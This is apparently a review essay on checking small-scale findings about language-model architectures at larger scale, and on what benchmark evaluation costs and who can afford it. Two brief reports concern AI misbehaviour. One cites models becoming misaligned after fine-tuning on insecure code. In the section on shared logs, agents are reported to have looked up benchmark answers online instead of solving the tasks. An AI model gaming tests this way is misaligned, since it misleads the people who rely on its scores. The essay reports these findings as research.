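A group should set its predictions before the larger run starts. Each prediction needs a direction, a size and a result that would count against it, such as "Canon layers will raise MMLU accuracy by at least one point at 3 billion parameters". The group should also decide in advance which results would leave the question open. Otherwise it may treat a score near chance as a refutation. Before paying for the run, it can test released models of the planned size on the benchmark. If they all score near chance, the run can't test the prediction, and the group should use its compute on a prediction that the run can test.

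One larger size can show whether an effect survives, but not whether it is growing or shrinking. That takes at least two larger sizes, and they should be far apart. If the measured effect has a standard error of s at each size, the standard error of its trend per tenfold increase in parameters is

SE(trend) = √2 × s / log₁₀(N₂ / N₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are the two sizes. The logarithm is 0.79 for 1.3 and 8 billion parameters but only 0.30 for 1.3 and 2.6 billion, so the closer pair gives a trend 2.6 times less certain. Lourie and colleagues give similar advice for scaling laws, recommending two well-separated sizes to fit the law and a third to check it. Rankings from a single scale are also unreliable outside language modelling. Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026), in *PhysicsBench*, ranked 66 models that generate engineering designs or predict how they will perform. The best model changed with the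 amount of training data in six of the seven tasks.

Even a confirming run is usually smaller than the models the theory is about. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *MLS-Bench*, where they built 140 tasks to test whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods. They keep the original scale where feasible. Otherwise they shrink the experiment as little as possible, and only if the smaller version still ranks the existing methods in their published order. A group can run the same check before it adds its own design. The check is weak when there are few methods to rank, since a test that ranked methods at random would put three in the right order one time in six, and five one time in 120. A new method may also respond to scale differently from the old ones, so passing the check doesn't guarantee that the new method will keep its rank in larger models.

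How well small models predict results at larger scale also depends on the benchmark. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on 25 collections of text and measured how accurately results from small models predicted which collections were best for the largest ones. MMLU and ARC took much less compute to predict than HellaSwag, and SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size. Heineman and colleagues found the same contrast between ARC Easy and SocialIQA. Both studies ranked training text, so neither shows which benchmarks would distinguish between two architectures.

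Forecasts from small runs also depend on how researchers choose the runs and fit the curve. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) provides a way to compare these methods with little compute. It trained more than 1,000 language models with up to a billion parameters, then fitted a program that predicts the loss of a new run. A hundred predictions take 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the real runs would take about 3,500 GPU-hours. Each method used data from runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs to predict the loss at 20 times as much compute. No combination of sampling method and curve was best for both language models and models that match images with text. The benchmark scores language-model forecasts only by loss, and a factor of 20 is a small step, since an 8-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens takes about 300 times as many GPU-hours as Allen-Zhu's longest playground runs.

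### Allen-Zhu's 64 runs

The most extensive recent check of small-scale verdicts about architecture is Allen-Zhu's set of 64 training runs. Sixteen compare Transformers with and without Canon layers. The other 48 compare Mamba2, GLA and Gated DeltaNet, each with and without extra Canon layers. The models have 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on one trillion tokens, or two trillion for some of the smallest Transformers. One run at 8 billion parameters takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000.

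Allen-Zhu trained every design with its two or three best learning rates from a wider search. He also gave the three linear models equal memory and divided their parameters in the same way. By default, Gated DeltaNet has 1.5 times as much memory per block as GLA, and Mamba2 has twice as much, so a better score might come from the memory's size rather than the way the model updates it. He shrank the output gate (the part that rescales a layer's output) in GLA and Gated DeltaNet, which freed as much as a third of the layer's parameters for other uses. To check the baseline, he compared his plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer with one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, and his scored 2.5 points higher on ten standard tests.

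The table compares Allen-Zhu's earlier findings from the playground, where models had under 100 million parameters, with the results of ordinary pretraining at two scales.

| Finding in the playground | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed in every matched comparison |
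| With Canon layers, reduced position encoding helps on inputs longer than those in training | Visible | Visible, for the two changes together |
| Extra Canon layers help GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Confirmed in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | All within noise | Confirmed |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and Gated DeltaNet | Not visible | Seen only in separate runs, with no published results |
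| Linear models are worse at finding information in the prompt | Visible, but less convincing | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | Untestable, with scores near chance | Still untestable |

The null result in the first row was misleading. In the larger runs, Transformers with Canon layers scored higher on lm-eval than those without in all eight pairs with the same learning rate. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen one time in 256. The larger runs used better text as well as more training, and Allen-Zhu can't say which of the two revealed the gain.

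#### The token saving

Allen-Zhu also expressed the gain as training saved. If the plain Transformer trains on T tokens, and the model with Canon layers first reaches its final MMLU accuracy after t tokens, then

saving = 1 − t / T

At 8 billion parameters, t was about 0.72 trillion and T was one trillion, a saving of 28%. The saving was 32% at 3 billion parameters and about 25% at 1.3 billion, so Allen-Zhu gives a round figure of 30% for the largest size and sees no sign that the saving declines as models grow. Because accuracy fluctuates between checkpoints, one with unusually high accuracy could make t too small. Smoothing the curve or moving the target by a point gave savings of 25% to 34% at 8 billion parameters, but about 21% to 46% at 1.3 billion. Results from the playground had predicted that Canon layers would help, but not by how much.

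In GLA, the saving from extra Canon layers shrinks as models grow, from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. A test at only 1.3 billion parameters would therefore have given a poor estimate of the saving at 8 billion.

#### GLA and Gated DeltaNet

Canon layers were also meant to test whether Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory update does much beyond mixing neighbouring tokens. The table gives lm-eval scores.

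| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | GLA with Canon | Gated DeltaNet with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

At the two smaller sizes, Canon layers eliminate Gated DeltaNet's lead, as the theory predicts. The test is much weaker at 8 billion parameters, where the lead was only 0.4 points without Canon layers and 0.2 with them. On MMLU, the lead fell from 1.8 points to 1.0. Training loss is better evidence at that size because it averages over far more text than a benchmark does. Without Canon layers, GLA's loss stayed above Gated DeltaNet's throughout training, but with them the two curves nearly coincide.

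The update is supposed to correct what the memory already holds, which should help a model recall facts from its prompt, so retrieval is a more direct test of it. With Canon layers in both designs and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet found a stated birth year 47.9%, 54.9% and 68.2% of the time as model size increased. GLA found it 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6% of the time, so the update gave no consistent advantage.

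#### The retrieval gap

Standard scores don't show how much worse all the linear models are than Transformers at this task. With Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet beat the matching Transformer on lm-eval at every size. But with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model found the birth year 50.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the Transformer with Canon layers. Unfamiliar prompt lengths don't explain the difference, because the smaller linear models were also less accurate than Transformers of their size, despite training on sequences of 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, three to four times as long as the Transformers' sequences.

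The gap narrows as models grow. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the weakest linear model scored 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters, and every linear model scored at least 94.9% at 8 billion. The runs therefore support the theory that linear models learn retrieval more slowly, but not the theory that they can't learn it. Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that ten times as much training would close the gap at these lengths.

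### Are the small tasks the better judge?

Allen-Zhu concluded that, for telling architectures apart, the playground is closer to being the standard against which to check the large runs, although he began with the opposite view. The playground reveals differences in multi-step retrieval at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run, while even the largest models can barely do the two-hop birth-year task.

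The playground has a good record so far, with five of its seven findings holding in the published large runs. If the small tasks had no predictive value and each finding had an even chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time. But four of the five concern Canon layers, so they are not independent successes. They also predict only a direction or a ranking, which is easier to get right than a size.

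The playground has proved reliable only for differences that large runs can measure, and Allen-Zhu proposes to trust it for multi-step reasoning as well. Large models would score near chance on such reasoning whether the playground had correctly identified which designs learn it faster or its ranking were an artefact of invented names and closed loops. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore close to 1, and the evidence for the multi-hop ranking still comes only from the playground.

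He also tested his own designs. He created the tasks, the Canon layers and the revised versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet, then ran the experiments that supported them. Several of his choices reduce this concern. He used strong baselines, made the code and results public, and trained the linear models for two to three times as many steps as the Transformers, which makes their poor retrieval harder to dismiss. Other developers have found similar ideas promising enough to use short convolutions in two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, but only a controlled comparison by another group would test the verdict independently.

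The multi-hop prediction may be testable without a larger model. Allen-Zhu recommends that developers include simple two-hop examples from early in pretraining. A group could train a Transformer and a linear model of 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with such examples. If the Transformer needed fewer examples to learn the skill, the playground's ranking would have held in conditions much closer to real language-model training.

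### The dispute over loss

Loss would be a convenient measure for checking a small-scale verdict in larger models, because it responds at every scale. Lourie and colleagues rely on it, assuming that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. They take this assumption from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that it held across model sizes, hyperparameters, architectures and tokenizers. Lourie and colleagues' own pre-norm and post-norm models were consistent with it on tests such as ARC Easy.

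Allen-Zhu's results are hard to reconcile with this assumption. The table shows four of his 8-billion-parameter models. The last column averages 12 scores, mostly for answering questions about a supplied passage.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.60 | 64.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.38 | 61.3% |
| Transformer with Canon | 9.19 | 64.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet with Canon | 9.20 | 62.1% |

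The plain Transformer has the worst perplexity but does better on the passages than either version of Gated DeltaNet. The two models with Canon layers have almost identical perplexities, but the Transformer is far more reliable at finding a stated birth year among unrelated text.

When designs are compared by average loss, a slight advantage in stored knowledge can hide a serious weakness in recall. In the text used by Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, recall could supply 6.4% of the tokens. Suppose one design's loss is 0.5 higher on those tokens, which means it gives the right token about 39% less probability. This adds 0.064 × 0.5 = 0.032 to its average loss. If its loss is 0.034 lower on the other tokens, the two differences cancel and the designs tie.

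The evidence doesn't refute the assumption outright, because the assumption is about loss on the training text and the perplexities were measured on Wikipedia. Comparing GLA and Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers gives a closer test, because their training losses on identical data are nearly equal. Their retrieval scores were within two points of each other at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters but 16.5 points apart at 3 billion. With only two or three runs of each design, the gap at 3 billion may be due to chance.

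*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case against the assumption. It compares an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model of 36 layers with a "looped" model that has 28 layers and passes through eight of them twice. Both trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model had a higher loss, even late in a text, but it solved more GSM8K mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples. With eight examples, the ordinary model did almost as well. Kapl and colleagues averaged over three choices of examples, which does not show how much the result would vary between training runs.

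These findings suggest that loss is a fair way to compare models only in some cases. Pre-norm and post-norm Transformers look up earlier tokens in the same way, and ARC Easy mostly tests stored knowledge, so loss and accuracy were unlikely to diverge. A linear model and a Transformer differ in their ability to recall earlier tokens, and an average loss can hide that difference. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking the link between loss and ability on a few tasks in each new comparison. For a theory about recall, one of those tasks should require recall.

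### Verdicts that changed with scale

Research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, shows how a verdict can fail in larger models. For example, a model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" should continue with "short". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that the main mechanism may be induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The strongest evidence came from small attention-only models, where the researchers could intervene and work out the circuit. For large models they had mainly correlations, which they acknowledged other factors might explain.

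The rival candidates are function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared both kinds in 12 released models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled the highest-ranked heads of one kind by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Many heads score fairly high on both measures, so the researchers left the top 2% of the other kind untouched.

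In the 70-million-parameter model, disabling induction heads had a similar effect to disabling function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. A study of only the smallest model would have missed this difference.

Yin and Steinhardt, however, attribute most of the disagreement with the earlier verdict to the choice of measure rather than to scale. The 2022 work measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affects this difference more than disabling function-vector heads does. Repeating the original experiment in larger models with the same measure would therefore have seemed to confirm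 the original verdict. A larger run protects against errors of scale but not against errors in the choice of measure.

The length of training can also affect which mechanism researchers find. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, so a briefly trained model may contain only induction heads. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that the first mechanism helps the second develop. Architecture also matters. Kapl and colleagues found that, at 3 billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced in-context performance more in the looped model than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained important.

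#### Effects that grow with compute

Sometimes the same design stays better at larger scale, but the size of its advantage changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4.

An advantage grows in this way if the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as A × C^(−a) for the old design and B × C^(−b) for the new one, where C is compute. The new design matches the old one with less compute, C′, and setting the two losses equal gives

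gain = C / C′ ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a is 0.075 and b is 0.1, the gain is proportional to C^0.25, so it rises tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and estimated a gain of 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so this estimate depends heavily on the fitted exponents. They also caution that researchers have put far less effort into learning how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. The rise from 7.9 to 29 is more reliable because it lies within the range they measured.

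Most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested showed no such growth. A modern Transformer and one without four later improvements, including better normalization and position encoding, improved with compute at almost the same rate. So groups shouldn't assume that every effect depends on scale, but they need to test two or three sizes to find out. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could even do worse in small models and better in large ones. A group that tested it only at small scale would reject it.

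### When a large-scale benchmark is indispensable

Experiments on small models can't settle a theory about scale. Suppose one theory is that a circuit forms only above 10 billion parameters, and its rival is that the circuit never forms. Both predict its absence from a 1-billion-parameter model, so finding it absent there has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same problem affects Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that only models with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code. An experiment on small models could show that another kind of training misaligns them, but not why insecure code consistently had this effect only in the largest models.

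Researchers also need a large-scale test when the claim is about a particular large model, or when they can't show that their small task depends on the same computation as the ability in dispute. In either case, the benchmark still has to meet the usual conditions.

How much training a test requires depends on the theory. Researchers can often test a claim about which internal computation produces an ability by intervening in released models, as Yin and Steinhardt did without training any. Testing a claim about an architectural part or a training process usually requires a new training run for each version, as in Allen-Zhu's experiments. A group that can do only a few such runs should use them to test the prediction on which the rival theories differ most, at a size where released models already score above chance on the benchmark.

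## What evaluation costs and whether it favours well-funded groups

A group that can't afford large training runs has to rely on small tasks and on models that other people trained. Evaluation could therefore favour well-funded groups, which can pay to run expensive benchmarks and to train models large enough to score on them, and which may also have more influence over which benchmarks and baselines other researchers accept. There is good evidence that some benchmarks are expensive and that the largest companies spend very large sums on computing. The evidence of unequal influence comes mainly from one leaderboard. So far, the claim that any of this has changed which theories of mechanism researchers accept is supported only by argument.

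### The price of running a benchmark

Running a trained model on exam questions takes very little compute compared with training it. A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations to predict a token and 6N to train on one. Suppose a group trains a model on 100 billion tokens and tests it on MMLU's 14,000 or so questions, with 1,000 tokens per question to leave room for worked examples. As a share of the training compute, the test takes

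(2N × 14 million) / (6N × 100 billion) ≈ 0.005%

Testing 154 checkpoints, the number that the developers of the Pythia models published for each one, raises the share to only 0.7%.

Agents cost far more to test. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, under the control of a program called a scaffold. One attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by agents built on nine models, using nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists prices for running one agent through one benchmark. The median was $22 for airline customer service and $276 for web tasks. The most expensive run, on a set of research questions called GAIA, cost $2,829.

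The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared evaluation data, collected many such prices in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The main figures match the original papers, but the post calls Ndzomga's total of $46,000 for 242 runs an independent reproduction of the leaderboard's cost. It isn't independent, because Ndzomga is one of the leaderboard's authors and used its recorded costs.

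The post also puts one evaluation on PaperBench at about $9,500. In this benchmark, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one paper cost $400 with OpenAI's o1 model, and that grading it with another model cost $66. The total is

20 × ($400 + $66) = $9,320

Renting a GPU for each attempt would add about $360 at the post's rate of $1.50 an hour.

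Some benchmarks are expensive because running them requires training models. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) contains 16 datasets of physics simulations, such as exploding stars and turbulent fluids. Its method for testing an architecture is to train it on each dataset for 12 hours on one H100 GPU, at each of five learning rates. This takes 16 × 5 × 12 = 960 H100-hours, or about $2,400 at $2.50 an hour. *PhysiX* (2025) gives a figure of 96 H100-hours for eight datasets because it counts only the best run on each. Most of the cost is for tuning, which a fair comparison needs. Ohana and colleagues reported no error bars, citing their limited compute budget. Repeating each dataset's best run with two new seeds would have added 384 H100-hours per architecture.

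Repeated runs multiply all these prices. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, as the EvalEval post calculates. Eight runs reduce the error due to luck in a single run by a factor of √8, or 2.8, but they don't reduce the error from having few tasks or scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's records to estimate how much each source of error matters. They define reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks, its highest possible value on one benchmark is

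M / (M + S/n)

where M is the variance between models, S is the variance caused by some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 and four limit it to 0.80, however many tasks the group adds. On the real data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected figure from 0.44 to 0.75, which suggests that a group should find its main source of error before paying for repeats.

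Few theories of mechanism need agent benchmarks. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, its tools and many abilities at once, so it is a poor measure of whether a model uses induction or direct retrieval. Recall tasks and two-step questions cost almost nothing to run.

### The price of training a model that can score

For a theory about architecture or training, the main expense is the models themselves. Each run with 8 billion parameters costs about $100,000, so even one matched pair costs more than 20 PaperBench evaluations. Large companies can easily afford this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023 (November 2026 entry in its publication list, *Our latest work*). At that rate, Anthropic spends $100,000 about every 80 seconds, although the total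 covers all its computing, not only research.

Figures that compare companies with universities are older. The EvalEval post cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who found that industry's models in 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. They also found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The spending figures suggest the gap has since grown, but they cover only one of the two groups.

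Bendi-Ouis and colleagues argue that benchmarks which separate only large models exclude researchers with little compute, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The price of confirming a result at large scale makes this plausible. But the results don't necessarily favour rich groups' theories. Allen-Zhu's trillion-token runs revealed a benefit of Canon layers that academic-scale runs had missed, and would have done so whoever had proposed the layers. A cheap experiment can be less fair than an expensive one, as when trying only widely spaced learning rates made Mamba seem unable to recall. The more realistic danger is that a poor group's correct theory may remain unconfirmed while a rich group can keep testing its own.

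### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of unequal influence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models using votes from users, who send a prompt to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants of a model and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, while academic labs tested none between January and March 2025.

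Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. If each rating has a standard error of s, the highest rating among ten identical variants is on average about 1.5s too high, and the highest among 50 is about 2.2s too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so luck easily explains it, but a provider that could choose to publish the higher rating would have gained four places.

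In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators replied that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies tested more because they developed more. They estimated the score inflation from picking the best variant at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 variants in another. The operators objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of ability between variants, which is a fair criticism of the estimate's size but not of the effect's direction. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the operators' first public response had not addressed the problem of choosing the best result.

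The two sides also dispute who receives the data from users' prompts and votes, although their figures are closer than they seem. The operators say that open models account for 40.9% of contests and that Singh and colleagues wrongly reported 8.8%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7% of the data to models whose weights are public but whose training data or code is not, for a total of about 39%. Google and OpenAI received about 20% each. This data may help companies train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses another model to judge answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts, so the experiment shows a benefit on similar prompts but not how many places a model would gain on the Arena.

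Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which had submitted models to the Arena, and the operators were defending their own site. The operators have since changed some of their rules. In its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Providers can still test several variants, see the results in private and release the one they like best.

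The Arena ranks finished products, and its votes are weak evidence about how a model works. For theories of mechanism, the nearest equivalent to an advantage on the Arena is influence over which baselines researchers copy. The poorly tuned AdamW recipe shows that a popular baseline can distort many comparisons, but it does not show that wealthy groups benefited.

Control over access to models is a more direct advantage. Outside researchers can query a closed model but can't intervene on its internal state, which is why the experiments on features inside GPT-4o and injected thoughts in Claude came from the companies that made those models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that even outside safety testers depend on the companies' goodwill. Some had only days to study a model before its release, and they shared a connection with other testers that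 limited how many queries they could make.

### Falling prices and published models

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024. If the 13-fold rate applied to PaperBench, a model could match the results of o1's $8,000 of attempts a year later for about $600.

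Cheaper answers help a group that wants to repeat an old result. A group that wants to test the newest model still pays that model's price, and longer tasks or more reasoning can use up the saving. Cheaper answers also don't lower the cost of training runs, although better training text has lowered the scale at which models start to score on tests such as MMLU.

Researchers without large budgets also benefit from what others publish. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A group can intervene on such a model directly. Pythia's developers published 2,464 checkpoints, and Yin and Steinhardt used some of them to find when induction heads appear, without training any models themselves.

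### What each remedy can do

Most proposals for cheaper evaluation aim to preserve a ranking of models, which is not the same as preserving a test between two theories.

| Remedy | Reported saving | Use for testing a theory of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions on static tests | 100 to 200 times | Little, because running the test is seldom the main expense |
| Fewer tasks for agents | About 2 to 3.5 times | Little |
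| Reduced versions of a benchmark | About half for PaperBench | Good only if the reduced version still needs the disputed computation |
| Precomputed result tables | Nearly everything, after a large initial expense | Good for designs in the table, none for new ones |
| Shared evaluation logs | The price of repeating the runs | Good for measuring noise and finding shortcuts |
| Open models with checkpoints | The price of training them | Good for theories about internal computation |
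| Public compute programmes | Someone else pays | Good for theories about architecture or training |

#### Using fewer questions

Static tests contain many questions that rank models the same way. The EvalEval post reports that Perlitz and colleagues cut the compute for HELM, a large suite of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. tinyBenchmarks estimates MMLU scores from 100 questions with an error of about 2%. For a model that scores 50%, a random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average.

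Many of these methods start with a table of which past models answered which questions correctly. They group questions that the same models tend to get right, test a new model on one question from each group, and weight the answers by group size. Building the table can cost more than the method saves. If nobody has published the answers and a team has to run 50 models on the full test to get them, the method breaks even only after testing about 50 new models.

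The method also assumes that new models resemble old ones. *Anchor Points* (2023) found that the patterns did not carry over well to every model. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, reports that the advantage over random sampling can shrink when new models are much stronger than earlier ones, so random sampling remains competitive. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also describes the methods as sensitive to such shifts. The methods may therefore work worst for the strongest models, whose scores attract the most interest.

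A new architecture could cause the same problem, because questions chosen using past Transformers' answers may not reveal where a linear model differs. The remaining error also matters more for testing theories than for ranking models. Canon layers raised MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters, a gain about the size of tinyBenchmarks' error. A group with a theory should instead pick as many questions as it can on which the rival theories disagree.

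#### Using fewer tasks for agents

Ndzomga's method for agents keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about their ability is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.09 at p = 0.9. This removed 44% to 70% of tasks, a saving of 1.8 to 3.3 times and slightly less than the EvalEval post reports. Across the strategies that Ndzomga compared, the best one still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order when it had to rank agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Predictions of their actual scores became much less accurate. The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four. A theory that predicts the size of an effect needs accurate scores as well as a correct order.

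#### Reduced versions and precomputed tables

Reduced versions can change what a benchmark measures. PaperBench Code-Dev grades an agent's code without running it, which lowers the cost to about $4,200. In Starace and colleagues' tests with o1, Code-Dev scores correlated at only 0.48 with full-benchmark scores, so they accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full scores. Code-Dev may be enough for a rough first check, but it would be a poor test of any theory about how agents debug their experiments.

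When the test itself trains a model, using fewer questions saves almost no computation, because the group still has to train the model first. A precomputed table of results avoids this training. Building NAS-Bench-101 took more than 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips to train many small image-recognition networks and record their scores. Anyone comparing ways of searching for good designs can now look up those scores. This works well for designs in the table, but the table doesn't include new kinds of layer. It also contains only the outcomes its makers measured, so researchers can't use it to study interventions on a network's internal state unless its makers also published the weights.

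#### Shared logs and open models

Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, and Hardy and colleagues based most of their analysis on the leaderboard's records without paying to repeat the runs. Logs can also show that a score is misleading. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and a scaffold that had leaked test data. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever converts logs from different tools into one format. The coalition claims in its post that using each expensive evaluation twice would save more than all the compression methods combined, but gives no calculation to support this.

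Logs of individual answers are much more useful than average scores for testing a theory of mechanism. A group can use them to check whether a model fails only on questions that need the disputed step, and to estimate the noise before training anything. But two mechanisms can produce the same text, and the group needs the model's weights to tell them apart. It also needs checkpoints to see when a mechanism formed. Open model suites supply both weights and checkpoints, but they can show the effect of a different architecture or different training data only if the developers also trained and published a matched model with that change.

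#### Public compute programmes

When no such model exists, someone must pay for new training runs. Governments have begun to give researchers computing time, for example through the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which started in 2024. Lourie and colleagues' full comparison of pre-norm and post-norm took about as much compute as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model, so a modest grant could cover thorough tuning of small models. A confirming run at 8 billion parameters needs a much larger grant, and the matched baseline needs another of the same size. Groups with rival theories could apply for a grant together, agree on their predictions before training starts, and publish the checkpoints so that others can look for the mechanism in them.
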